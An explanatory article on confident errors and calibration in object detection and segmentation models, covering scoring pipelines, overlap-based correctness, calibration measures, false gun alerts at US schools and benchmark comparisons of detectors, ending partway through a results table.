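# Confident errors in object detection and image segmentation: evidence, causes and remedies

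## How detectors and segmenters score their own output

An object detector finds and names the objects in an image. It returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Segmentation models work at the pixel level. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class label, while instance segmentation outlines each object separately with its own mask, label and score. Driver-assistance systems, medical imaging software and surveillance cameras all use such models, and the software around them usually relies on the score to decide which outputs to act on. It is therefore likely to act on a confident error, which is a wrong box, mask or pixel label with a high score. Overconfidence means that scores run too high over a whole group of predictions. Distinguishing it from a confident error requires some knowledge of where the scores come from.

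### From photograph to boxes

A detector starts from thousands of candidate boxes laid over the image in a regular pattern. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine reference boxes ("anchors", in three sizes and three shapes) at each of about 2,400 positions, for a total of about 21,600 candidates. A small network adjusts the edges of each candidate and gives it an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object. A few hundred of the best candidates go on to a second stage, which names the class. Other detectors skip the preselection and classify every candidate directly. RetinaNet, introduced in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017), scores about 100,000 anchors per image. YOLO26, a current real-time detector described in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), has 8,400 candidates. In a street photograph,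 nearly all candidates lie on road, wall or sky, so even a tiny rate of false high scores matters. If one in 10,000 candidates wrongly received a high score, RetinaNet would be left with ten boxes that contain no object.

For each candidate, the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into scores with either a softmax or a sigmoid. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the scores add up to 1 and raising one lowers the others. It needs an explicit option for "none of these", so *Fast R-CNN* (2015), whose classifier Ren and colleagues reused as their second stage, adds a background class to the object classes. A sigmoid, 1/(1 + *e*^−z), converts each logit z independently, treating each class as a yes/no question. RetinaNet uses sigmoids, and a candidate counts as background when every class scores low.

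Suppose a candidate covers the pedestrian and part of the bicycle, and its logits are 4 for person, 2 for bicycle, 0 for car and 1 for background. Softmax gives person 0.83, bicycle 0.11, background 0.04 and car 0.02. Independent sigmoids give person 0.98, bicycle 0.88 and car 0.50, which add up to 2.36. A network trained with sigmoids would learn different logits, so this example doesn't show that sigmoid detectors score higher. Neither formula guarantees that boxes with a score of 0.98 are right 98% of the time, so their accuracy has to be measured.

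Detectors of this kind usually produce several boxes for the same object because, as *Soft-NMS* (2017) explains, nothing in the network forces it to produce only one. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. Within each class, it keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the highest-scoring box left. RetinaNet first drops boxes that score below 0.05, then removes duplicates at an overlap of 0.5. Because the procedure runs separately for each class, a "bicycle" box and a "motorcycle" box around the same bicycle can both survive. The step also changes which scores are left to compare with the ground truth.

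Some newer designs do not need duplicate removal. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that makes a fixed number of predictions, far more than a typical image has objects. Training pairs each labelled object with exactly one prediction and teaches the model to output "no object" for the rest. YOLO26 can either output at most 300 detections without duplicate removal or apply duplicate removal to all 8,400 candidates, which is slower and usually a little more accurate.

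The detector outputs a ranked list of detections. For the street photograph, the list might be: person 0.97, car 0.94, bicycle 0.81, person 0.34 (a shadow on the pavement), bench 0.12. The software then discards every detection that scores below an operating threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the three real objects, while 0.3 also keeps the shadow labelled as a person. The right threshold depends on the purpose. In *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, Adeniji et al. (2026) kept every detection scored 0.10 or higher because they wanted to study false alarms.

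### Masks and pixel labels

YOLO-type instance segmentation models keep this pipeline and add a mask to each detection. YOLO26 computes a set of shared maps once per image and a list of weights for each object. The weighted sum of the maps gives a raw number at every pixel, which determines whether the model assigns that pixel to the object. A mask therefore has two kinds of confidence, a score for the object as a whole ("this is a car, 0.94") and a score for each pixel inside the box ("this pixel is part of the car, 0.60"). These can go wrong separately, so a model can be right about the car but badly wrong about where its edge is.

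*Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues, 2022) treats each pixel score as the probability that the pixel belongs to the mask. A score of 0.02 is therefore a confident prediction that the pixel is outside the mask. If the pixel does belong to the car, that prediction is a confident error, just as a score of 0.98 would be for a pixel of road.

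Semantic segmentation doesn't use boxes. The model scores every pixel for each class and assigns the highest-scoring class as its label. There are no duplicates to remove and normally no threshold, so every pixel gets a label, even if it shows something the model never learned to recognise. A 640-by-640 photograph yields 409,600 labels. The labels don't separate objects of the same class, so two cars parked bumper to bumper become one patch of "car".

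Combining good pixel scores also does not give a good score for a region. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) makes this point about judging whether the road ahead of a vehicle is clear. If 1,000 pixels each have a 0.99 chance of being free, multiplying them gives about 0.00004 for the region, yet the road is very probably clear, because errors on neighbouring pixels tend to occur together. The paper also notes that an object detector lists only the objects it finds and gives no probability that a region is empty.

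### When a box counts as correct

Predicted boxes rarely match the true ones exactly, so researchers measure how closely they match. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). IoU for masks is calculated the same way, by counting pixels. Duplicate removal also uses IoU, to compare predicted boxes with each other.

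As an example, suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 80 pixels wide and 200 tall, an area of 16,000. A predicted box of the same size is 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 60 × 200 = 12,000 pixels and together cover 16,000 + 16,000 − 12,000 = 20,000, so the IoU is 12,000 / 20,000 = 0.60. If the predicted box is also 40 pixels too low, the shared area falls to 60 × 160 = 9,600 and the covered area rises to 22,400. The IoU is then 0.43, although a person would still clearly see the box as being on the pedestrian.

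The usual cut-off is 0.5, so the box with an IoU of 0.60 counts as correct and the one with 0.43 counts as an error. At a stricter cut-off of 0.75, both are errors. If a detector produces many boxes like the 0.60 one and scores them all at 0.9, its scores look justified at the 0.5 cut-off and far too high at 0.75. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (Küppers, 2023) states that any comparison of a detector's scores with its correctness depends on the IoU chosen. The class score also does not directly measure how well the box fits. COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs used as a standard test, averages its accuracy figure over ten cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95. This is sensible for ranking detectors, but it does not settle which boxes count as errors.

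Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, sorted detection errors into types using two cut-offs, 0.5 for a match and 0.1 for no meaningful contact. Four of their types cover most of the ground:

| Kind of error | Rule | In the street photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | A "motorcycle" box drawn neatly around the bicycle |
| Wrong place | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | The "person" box at 0.43 |
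| Duplicate | Right class and place, but another box already matches the object | A second "person" box on the pedestrian |
| Nothing there | IoU of 0.1 or less with every labelled object | A "person" box around the shadow |

They add a fifth type for boxes with both the wrong class and the wrong location, and a sixth for missed objects. A missed object has no box and therefore no score, so it cannot be a confident error in the sense used for detectors, though it may still be dangerous on a road.

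How much each kind of error matters depends on the application. Bolya and colleagues give the example of a tumour detector, which must find the tumour but can place the box badly because a doctor can correct it by hand. For a robot about to grasp something, a small misplacement may be the error that matters most. A single count of "confident errors" does not distinguish between such cases.

Non-maximum suppression does not remove every duplicate. Suppose one "person" box covers the top 150 pixels of the pedestrian's height and another covers the bottom 130, both at full width. Their IoUs with the true box are 0.75 and 0.65, so either would count as correct on its own. They share only 80 of 200 pixels of height, which gives an IoU of 0.40 with each other, so suppression at a threshold of 0.5 keeps both. Only one can be matched to the pedestrian, and the matching rule can determine whether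 the other is a confident error. In the procedure that Bolya and colleagues describe for computing accuracy, the box with the greatest overlap is matched, whereas Adeniji et al. match boxes in order of score. If the upper box scores 0.70 and the lower one 0.95, the overlap rule makes the lower box an error at 0.95, while the score rule makes it correct and the upper box an error at 0.70.

"Nothing there" only means that nobody labelled anything there. Jocher and colleagues found a substantial number of unlabelled objects in the images they used to train a text-prompted version of YOLO26, and a trained detector could reliably find these objects. If a test set had the same gaps, each such detection would count as a false alarm, quite possibly with a high score.

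### Calibration

With a rule for correctness in hand, scores can be held against it. A model is calibrated if its scores agree with how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition for image classifiers as

P(correct | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, extended the definition of calibration to detectors. Of 100 detections scored 0.9, 90 should have the right class and enough overlap with a real object. The score is therefore compared with precision, the share of reported detections that are correct. Accuracy can't be used because it requires counting all the candidates that the detector rightly rejected, and the output doesn't include them. Recall, the share of real objects found, can't be used because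 missed objects have no score to check. In semantic segmentation, every pixel has a label and a score, so ordinary accuracy works.

No finite test contains enough detections scored at exactly 0.9 to measure how often they are correct, so researchers group detections into bins by score, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) specifies that each item in a bin is a detection rather than an image, since one image can produce hundreds of detections. A reliability diagram plots the share correct in each bin against the score. Perfect calibration follows the diagonal. A curve below the diagonal means that scores exceed the share correct (overconfidence), and a curve above it means underconfidence. In segmentation, a single image has enough pixels for its own diagram, and *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable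 Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) uses this approach.

Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. A dramatic gap may rest on a handful of boxes. Binned calibration error takes account of this by weighting each bin's gap by the bin's share of all predictions:

calibration error = Σ (n_bin / n) × |share correct in bin − mean score in bin|.

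In an invented example, a detector makes 100 detections with a mean score of 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and 100 with a mean score of 0.3, of which 40 are correct. The gaps between mean score and fraction correct are 0.2 and 0.1. Each group forms a bin with half the weight, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The detector is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. The calibration error doesn't show this difference because the formula discards the sign of each gap, so a detector whose scores were all 0.15 too low would also get 0.15.

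Other measures give different values for the same 200 detections. If positive and negative gaps are allowed to cancel, the error is only 0.05, because the mean score is 0.60 and the share correct is 0.55. The maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin, is 0.2. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an overconfidence error that counts only bins where the score exceeds the share correct and weights each gap by the score, giving 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 here. The ordinary calibration error also depends on the mix of boxes. With 900 low-scoring detections instead of 100, and the same gaps, it would drop to 0.11. An operating threshold of 0.5 would remove the low-scoring group and raise it to 0.20.

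Calibration also differs from accuracy. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) points out that a model far from the best possible classifier can still be calibrated. If all 200 detections in the example had a score of 0.55, the calibration error would be exactly zero, but the scores would no longer help anyone tell a good box from a bad one. Average precision (AP), the standard accuracy measure for detectors, doesn't measure calibration. It is computed by sorting all detections by score and tracking precision and recall down the list, so only the order matters. Halving every score leaves AP unchanged (unless a threshold removes some detections) but may ruin calibration. Bolya and colleagues' term "incorrect calibration" can mislead, because it describes a wrong box outranking a right one, which is a fault of ranking.

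Guo and colleagues found overconfidence in practice. On a standard set of small images, a 110-layer classifier from the mid-2010s had an average score well above its accuracy, while a much older and less accurate 5-layer network had an average score that matched its accuracy. Overconfidence is not a general rule for neural networks, however. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found later families of image classifiers that are both highly accurate and well calibrated. These results all come from classifiers, which give one answer per image, so detectors need to be measured separately.

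### One wrong box and a pattern of wrong boxes

Even a perfectly calibrated detector makes confident errors, because calibration means that one in ten of the detections it scores at 0.9 is wrong. If a camera system produces 1,000 such detections in a day, about 100 will be errors. A detector with no errors at 0.9 would be miscalibrated, with scores that are too low. A photograph of a shadow labelled "person, 0.9" therefore shows that the detector made an error, but not that the score was too high. Judging that requires the error rate across the other detections scored 0.9.

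Whether a detector is overconfident depends on that count, and so can depend on which detections are grouped together. Küppers and colleagues found, for one detector on COCO, that calibration error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian stepping into the road first appears. If scores are too high at the edges and too low in the centre, the errors can cancel out and make the detector look well calibrated overall. Errors can also cancel between day and night images, or between near and distant objects.

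Judging calibration also takes a fair number of cases. Among 100 independent detections scored 0.9, a calibrated detector makes 10 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Twelve errors would be unremarkable, but the 30 errors in the invented example are more than six standard deviations above the average, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This calculation depends heavily on the detections being independent. If a detector labels the same shadow "person" in 30 successive video frames, that one shadow adds 30 errors to the count.

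## False alarms in deployed systems

Probably hundreds of school buildings in the United States use AI to look for weapons, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. One common type of system runs an object detector on footage from existing security cameras and sends any image that seems to show a gun to human reviewers, who decide whether to call the police. In late 2025, one such system flagged a student holding a bag of crisps and another flagged a student holding a clarinet, and police went to both schools.

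### The alert at Kenwood High School

The school district in Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced a gun detector made by Omnilert in 2023. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, who was 16, had a bag of Doritos with him as he waited with three friends outside the county's Kenwood High School for a lift home from football practice.

Baltimore County Public Schools gave a timeline in its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, two of the district's safety managers and a county police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, only alerts that the safety office validates go to the police. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for their information.

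At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officers arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The students later described what followed in a legal complaint, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* summarises. At least six police cars pulled up, and many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made the four teenagers kneel, handcuffed them and searched their clothes and bags, but found no gun.

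Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated how a cancelled alert could lead to an armed response. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation message. The principal told them that she noticed it only after talking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds, but the students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that she overrode the cancellation (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*). Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, and the inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get these messages.

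On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and police officers, among others. They allege unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence, and want a court to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. No court has ruled on the claims.

The students' complaint also alleges that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating. Reports of false alarms usually don't include a confidence score. If the allegation is true, this was a confident error. But the rating could be the network's raw score for one frame, a combination of several frames, or a number on Omnilert's own scale. Whether 90% was too high depends on how often other alerts with that rating were right.

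### What set off the detector

Omnilert's spokesman, Blake Mitchell, blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. He told The Baltimore Banner (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*) that the image looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it wasn't one. Allen disagreed and said the image police showed him looked like a bag of chips. He described his pose to a local television station as "two hands and one finger out", a quote reprinted in Hindustan Times' *AI flagged Doritos bag as gun, police handcuff four Maryland teens*.

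The inspector general concluded that the system had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag, according to The Baltimore Banner. Allen was holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers at a slight angle.

These explanations overlap, since Omnilert also mentioned how Allen held the bag. A detector scores a region of the image, and that region would have contained both the hand and whatever was in it. Movement is harder to reconcile with the other explanations. If the software examines single frames, as The Banner describes, it can respond to the position and angle of a hand but not to its motion.

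Anyone with the frame and the model could test the competing explanations by painting out the bag, changing the light or altering the fingers, and running the detector again after each change. A large drop in the score would suggest that the changed feature mattered. Omnilert says its privacy policy prevents it from sharing the image, so outsiders can't run this test.

Trained reviewers also disagreed about the image. Omnilert's monitoring staff approved the alert and forwarded it within seconds. Officials then cancelled it in two minutes. According to the complaint, they had recognised a bag of crisps.

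Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reportedly because the software analyzes objects and doesn't take a person's race into account. But a detector that receives no information about race can still make more false alarms for some groups, for instance if a dark object is harder to make out against dark skin. Finding out whether this one does would require counting its false alarms by group, because a single alert isn't enough to tell.

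### The clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, a detector made by another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The school went into lockdown and police rushed there. Officers saw from the camera footage that the suspected weapon was a clarinet. The student, who was wearing camouflage, had held it "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to the police report obtained by WKMG News 6 (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, 2025).

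Analysts at ZeroEyes's monitoring centre must confirm each detection before it goes to the police, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. In this case the analysts let the error through. Reviewers can't catch an error that they also make, and in security camera footage both a person and a detector can mistake a clarinet at a student's shoulder for a rifle.

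The company's co-founder, Sam Alaimo, told the Washington Post, "We don't think we made an error ..." in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. He was defending the decision to send police, which may have been reasonable given the picture. But the detection was still wrong, because the object labelled "gun" was a clarinet.

A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, review again failed to stop a false Omnilert alert from bringing police to a Baltimore County school. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that officers went to Parkville High School on a Friday evening, searched it while students waited elsewhere, and found no weapon.

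### The case for flagging anything doubtful

Omnilert says its system should send people anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. Myriam Rogers, the district's superintendent at the time, also argued in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling* that the program did its job by raising an alert for humans to check. On this view, the detector worked as designed and the failure at Kenwood was procedural.

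Nearly all of a gun detector's alerts could be false even if the system is working as it should, because missing a gun can be far worse than sending a reviewer a harmless image. Let p be the chance that an image shows a gun, F the harm from a false alert, and M the harm from a missed gun. Sending the image to a reviewer is better than withholding it when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). If missing a gun is 10,000 times as bad as wasting a few seconds of a reviewer's time, the system should send every image with more than about a 0.01% chance of showing a gun.

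The same formula gives a much higher threshold for sending armed officers, because F now includes the danger of police shooting an unarmed student. If a missed gun is ten times as bad as an armed response to a harmless student, police should go only when the chance of a gun is above about 9%. (This ratio, like the earlier one, is invented.) A low threshold therefore makes sense only if reviewers check each alert before it reaches the police. At Kenwood, the alert went to a principal and ten people in the police department as well as the safety office, so the reviewers could cancel it only after those people had received it.

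A low threshold also doesn't prevent every miss. Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025, when a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl there. The company told Undark that the gun never came into view of a camera running the software, in which case no threshold would have produced an alert.

### How many alerts are false

At Kenwood and Lawton Chiles, wrong detections passed the operating threshold and brought police to the schools. These cases are weak evidence of how often that happens, because such errors reach the news when something goes badly wrong afterwards. If the principal had seen the cancellation, nobody outside would have heard about the Kenwood alert, as with the many others that staff cancelled.

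Baltimore County is unusual because an official investigation examined those other alerts. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general reported that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required alerting law enforcement. Later accounts have changed the figure's meaning. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit cites the inspector general's finding that more than 99% of alerts were false positives that did not require a police response. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* says, without that qualification, that the inspector general found 99% were false positives.

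An alert that needs no call to the police can still be a correct detection, such as when the camera picks up the pistol on a resource officer's belt. A realistic toy gun is a borderline case, and ZeroEyes includes fake guns in the more than 1,000 guns it says it has identified. Most of the Baltimore County alerts were probably false, but the 1% figure doesn't give the exact share.

The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, claims that the county has 12 false positives a day, which would come to more than 4,000 a year and fits with "thousands of alerts". The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras. If each supplied one frame per second around the clock (an assumed rate), the detector would process about 820 million frames a day and raise a false alarm on roughly one in 68 million. Because frames that show a gun are even rarer than false alarms, almost every alert can be wrong even when the detector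 is right about almost every frame.

Omnilert's staff may also have removed some false alarms before the district saw them, as they had the chance to do at Kenwood. If they screened every alert, the thousands that reached the district had already passed one human review, and the detector's own precision was lower than the district's figures imply.

Even less data is available elsewhere. Jacobs reports that ZeroEyes has released little data on accuracy or false positives, and that the Florida district, which pays $250,000 for the service, gave no figures on how many alerts were real. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

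### What rarity does to a score

Test results may not carry over to schools, partly because guns appear far more often in tests. Suppose a company tests a detector on 1,000 image regions that show a gun and 1,000 that show harmless objects. The detector gives a score of 0.9 to 90 of the guns and 10 of the harmless objects. Of these 100 detections, 90 are correct, so the detector is calibrated at that score, meaning that the score matches how often it is right.

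Now the company installs the detector in a school where one candidate region in 10,000 shows a gun. Among a million candidates there are 100 guns and 999,900 harmless objects. If the detector behaves as it did in the test, 9 of the guns (9%) and 9,999 of the harmless objects (1%) get a score of 0.9. Only 9 of those 10,008 detections are correct, or about 0.09%. A detection scored 0.9 was very probably right in the test but is almost certainly wrong in the school, even though the detector's ability to tell guns from other things hasn't changed.

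The general rule is easiest to write in odds, meaning the chance of a gun divided by the chance of no gun:

odds in use = odds implied by the score × (odds of a gun in use / odds of a gun in the test).

For a score of 0.9 the implied odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds of a gun are 1 in the balanced test and 1/9,999 in the school, so the result is 9/9,999, again about 0.09%. Higher scores hold up better, but not by much:

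| Score, calibrated on a half-and-half test | Correct if 1 candidate in 100 is a gun | Correct if 1 candidate in 10,000 is a gun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9.1% |

For a detection in the school to be as likely right as wrong, its score would have to be 0.9999.

The calculation assumes that guns and harmless objects look the same in the school as they did in the test, which is probably not exactly true. A company may make its test hard by filling it with phones, tools and umbrellas, whereas most objects in view of a school camera are easy to reject. If only one harmless object in 10,000 scored 0.9 in the school, instead of one in 100, about 8% of the detections with that score would be correct. Distance and poor evening light could lower this percentage.

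This doesn't show whether or how Omnilert calibrated its detector, but it does mean that the alleged 90% rating and the inspector general's figure of under 1% could both be accurate without the detector having failed any test. Its scores would still be overconfident on the school's cameras, because calibration holds only for a particular mix of images. Recalibrating for the school could correct the scores. If the correction followed the odds rule above, the detections would stay in the same order and reviewers could keep checking the same pictures, but a principal might see a score of 0.09% beside one of them instead of 90%.

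## Measurements of detector scores against correctness

Researchers measure whether a detector's scores are too high overall by running it on photographs in which people have already labelled the objects. News reports of false alarms can't show this. The measured result depends heavily on what counts as a correct box and on which detections the comparison includes.

### Two definitions of calibration error

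The most common measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which Küppers and colleagues introduced in 2020. It is the binned calibration error with precision as the share correct:

D-ECE = Σ (n_bin / n) × |mean score in bin − precision in bin|.

Once a box passes the IoU cut-off, usually 0.5, how well it fits makes no further difference. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, objected that detection is a joint task of naming and placing objects, so the score should reflect both. Their localisation-aware error (LaECE) compares the score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. It does so for each class separately and then averages over the K classes, so that a common class such as "person" can't dominate:

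LaECE = (1/K) Σ_class Σ_bin (n_bin / n_class) × |mean score − precision × mean IoU of correct boxes|.

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, went further and set the cut-off to zero. In their version, LaECE₀, every box matched to an object contributes its actual IoU, and an unmatched box contributes 0:

LaECE₀ = (1/K) Σ_class Σ_bin (n_bin / n_class) × |mean score − mean IoU|.

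One of their examples is a box around a car with an IoU of 0.48. Suppose its score is 0.70 (an invented figure). For a single detection, each formula reduces to one gap:

| Measure | What the score should be | Error at a score of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| D-ECE, cut-off 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 |
| LaECE, cut-off 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 |
| LaECE₀ | 0.48 | 0.22 |

If the box fitted slightly better, with an IoU of 0.52, the ideal score under D-ECE would jump from 0 to 1 and the error would fall to 0.30. Under LaECE₀ the ideal score would move only from 0.48 to 0.52. Kuzucu and colleagues prefer LaECE₀ because a user who saw a score of 0 for the car could conclude that nothing was there, while a user who saw 0.48 would know that there was a loosely placed box. But a score that means "expected overlap" is awkward for anyone who only wants to know whether the object exists. Precision is what matters in a gun alert,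 and a loose box around a real gun is not an error worth penalising.

The two standards also conflict. Suppose a detector gives 100 boxes a score of 0.9, and 90 are correct with an average IoU of 0.8 while the other 10 overlap no object. D-ECE is zero, but the average IoU across all 100 boxes is 0.72, so LaECE₀ is 0.18 and the detector counts as overconfident. When Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated one detector for D-ECE, its D-ECE fell from 12.8% to 0.9%, but its LaECE rose from 13.2% to 16.3%.

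In *Beyond Classification*, Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023) give one definition that covers both kinds of error, in which the score should equal the expected value of a chosen function of the overlap (IoU). A step function at an IoU of 0.5 gives D-ECE, and the IoU itself gives the localisation-aware error. Another option is a ramp that rises from 0 at an IoU of 0.5 to 1 at perfect overlap, so that a box with an IoU of 0.75 counts as half correct. They also point out that binned estimates change with the choice of bins, and they replace the bins with a smooth average that gives the most weight to detections with similar scores.

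Kuzucu and colleagues criticise Popordanoska and colleagues for averaging D-ECE over COCO's ten IoU cut-offs, from 0.50 to 0.95. A box with an IoU of 0.74 passes five of the cut-offs and fails the other five. If its score is p, the average error is 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p, which is 0.5 whatever the score, so no score for that box is better than any other by this measure.

### Why average precision cannot show overconfidence

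Most published comparisons of detectors report average precision (AP), which depends only on the order of the scores and so can't reveal overconfidence. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021), in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, write it for one class as

AP = Σ (precision after i detections) × (increase in recall at detection i).

Suppose an image shows two pedestrians, and a detector returns three "person" boxes scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, of which the first and last are correct. AP is 1 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.83. The detector is slightly underconfident, since its mean score is 0.60 and the share of correct boxes is 0.67. If the scores were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 instead, AP would still be 0.83, but the detector would be badly overconfident, with a mean score of 0.98 and the same share correct.

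### Fourteen detectors compared

Kuzucu and colleagues measured 14 detectors on half of COCO's validation photographs. They used the other half to choose each detector's operating thresholds, minimising an accuracy error called LRP (localisation-recall-precision). LRP adds up the false alarms, the missed objects and the misplacement of correct boxes, then divides by the total number of false alarms, missed objects and correct boxes, so lower is better. The table shows the results before recalibration, in per cent. LaACE₀ is the average gap between each box's score and its IoU, calculated without bins.

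| Detector | LaECE₀ | LaACE₀ | LRP | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCaE | 10.6 | 21.4 | 40.7 | 65.0 |
| Co-DETR | 10.8 | 23.0 | 41.5 | 64.5 |
| Deformable DETR | 12.7 | 27.1 | 57.3 | 44.1 |
| GLIP | 13.0 | 25.3 | 49.0 | 55.7 |
| DINO | 13.6 | 26.9 | 53.6 | 50.4 |
| GFL | 13.7 | 28.5 | 59.3 | 43.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 13.8 | 27.5 | 46.9 | 58.3 |
| VFNet | 13.9 | 25.8 | 57.7 | 44.8 |
| PAA | 15.9 | 28.1 | 59.7 | 43.2 |
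| EVA | 17.4 | 21.2 | 41.2 | 64.5 |
| ATSS | 19.1 | 34.0 | 59.5 | 43.1 |
| RS R-CNN | 19.7 | 28.9 | 58.7 | 42.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0 | 29.9 | 60.4 | 40.1 |
| UP-DETR | 34.4 | 35.2 | 55.8 | 42.9 |

More accurate detectors in the table tend to be better calibrated, but the relationship is loose, with a rank correlation of about −0.7 between AP and LaECE₀. Co-DETR and EVA have the same AP, but EVA's LaECE₀ is much larger. Among the eight detectors with an AP between 40 and 45, LaECE₀ ranges from 12.7% to 34.4%, and UP-DETR has the highest LaECE₀ even though it is the most accurate of the eight by LRP. The ranking also depends on the calibration measure, as EVA is tenth by LaECE₀ and first by LaACE₀.

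How a detector is trained can affect its accuracy and calibration more than its design does. Earlier papers had trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes about 40 times smaller than COCO, with settings meant for COCO. Kuzucu and colleagues trained it four times longer and on larger images, which raised its AP from 26.8 to 36.1 and cut its D-ECE from 13.8% to 2.9%. A published figure for Deformable DETR therefore describes the particular trained copy that was tested.

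### Too high or too low

The errors in the table have no sign, so they don't separate overconfident detectors from underconfident ones. Kuzucu and colleagues describe only UP-DETR as overconfident, and they plot its scores against its overlaps. The two error columns also hint at whether a detector's errors run mostly in one direction. UP-DETR's average gap per box is barely larger than its binned error (35.2% against 34.4%), so within a bin nearly all its scores are off in the same direction. Faster R-CNN is similar, at 29.9% and 27.0%. For Deformable DETR the figures are 27.1% and 12.7%, so scores that are too high and too low largely cancel out.

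Older measurements suggest that Faster R-CNN and a related detector, R-FCN, are overconfident over at least part of their score range when a correct box needs an IoU of 0.75. Küppers and colleagues found that raising the required IoU from 0.6 to 0.75 increased D-ECE from 19.2% to 32.5% for Faster R-CNN and from 11.7% to 26.1% for R-FCN. A stricter cut-off lowers precision, which would have shrunk the gap between scores and precision wherever the scores were still below the precision. The increase must therefore come from bins where the scores ended up too high.

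Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, derived a formula that may bear on UP-DETR, which builds on DETR. DETR's training typically gives errors on background predictions only about a tenth of the weight of errors on objects. If a prediction has probability P of being the one that training pairs with an object, and w is the background weight, the object score that minimises the training loss is

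P / (P + w × (1 − P)).

With P = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the best score is 0.91, so the weighting alone would push a prediction with even odds above 0.9. Finding out whether the weighting explains UP-DETR's error would require retraining with other weights.

Underconfidence is less common in these measurements. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that object scores became underconfident in one comparison of Faster R-CNN's processing stages, so the direction of the error can depend on which stage is measured.

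### Newer detectors

In 2026, Mahin, Das and colleagues, in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in other conditions as well. They used ordinary binned calibration error with an IoU cut-off of 0.5:

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
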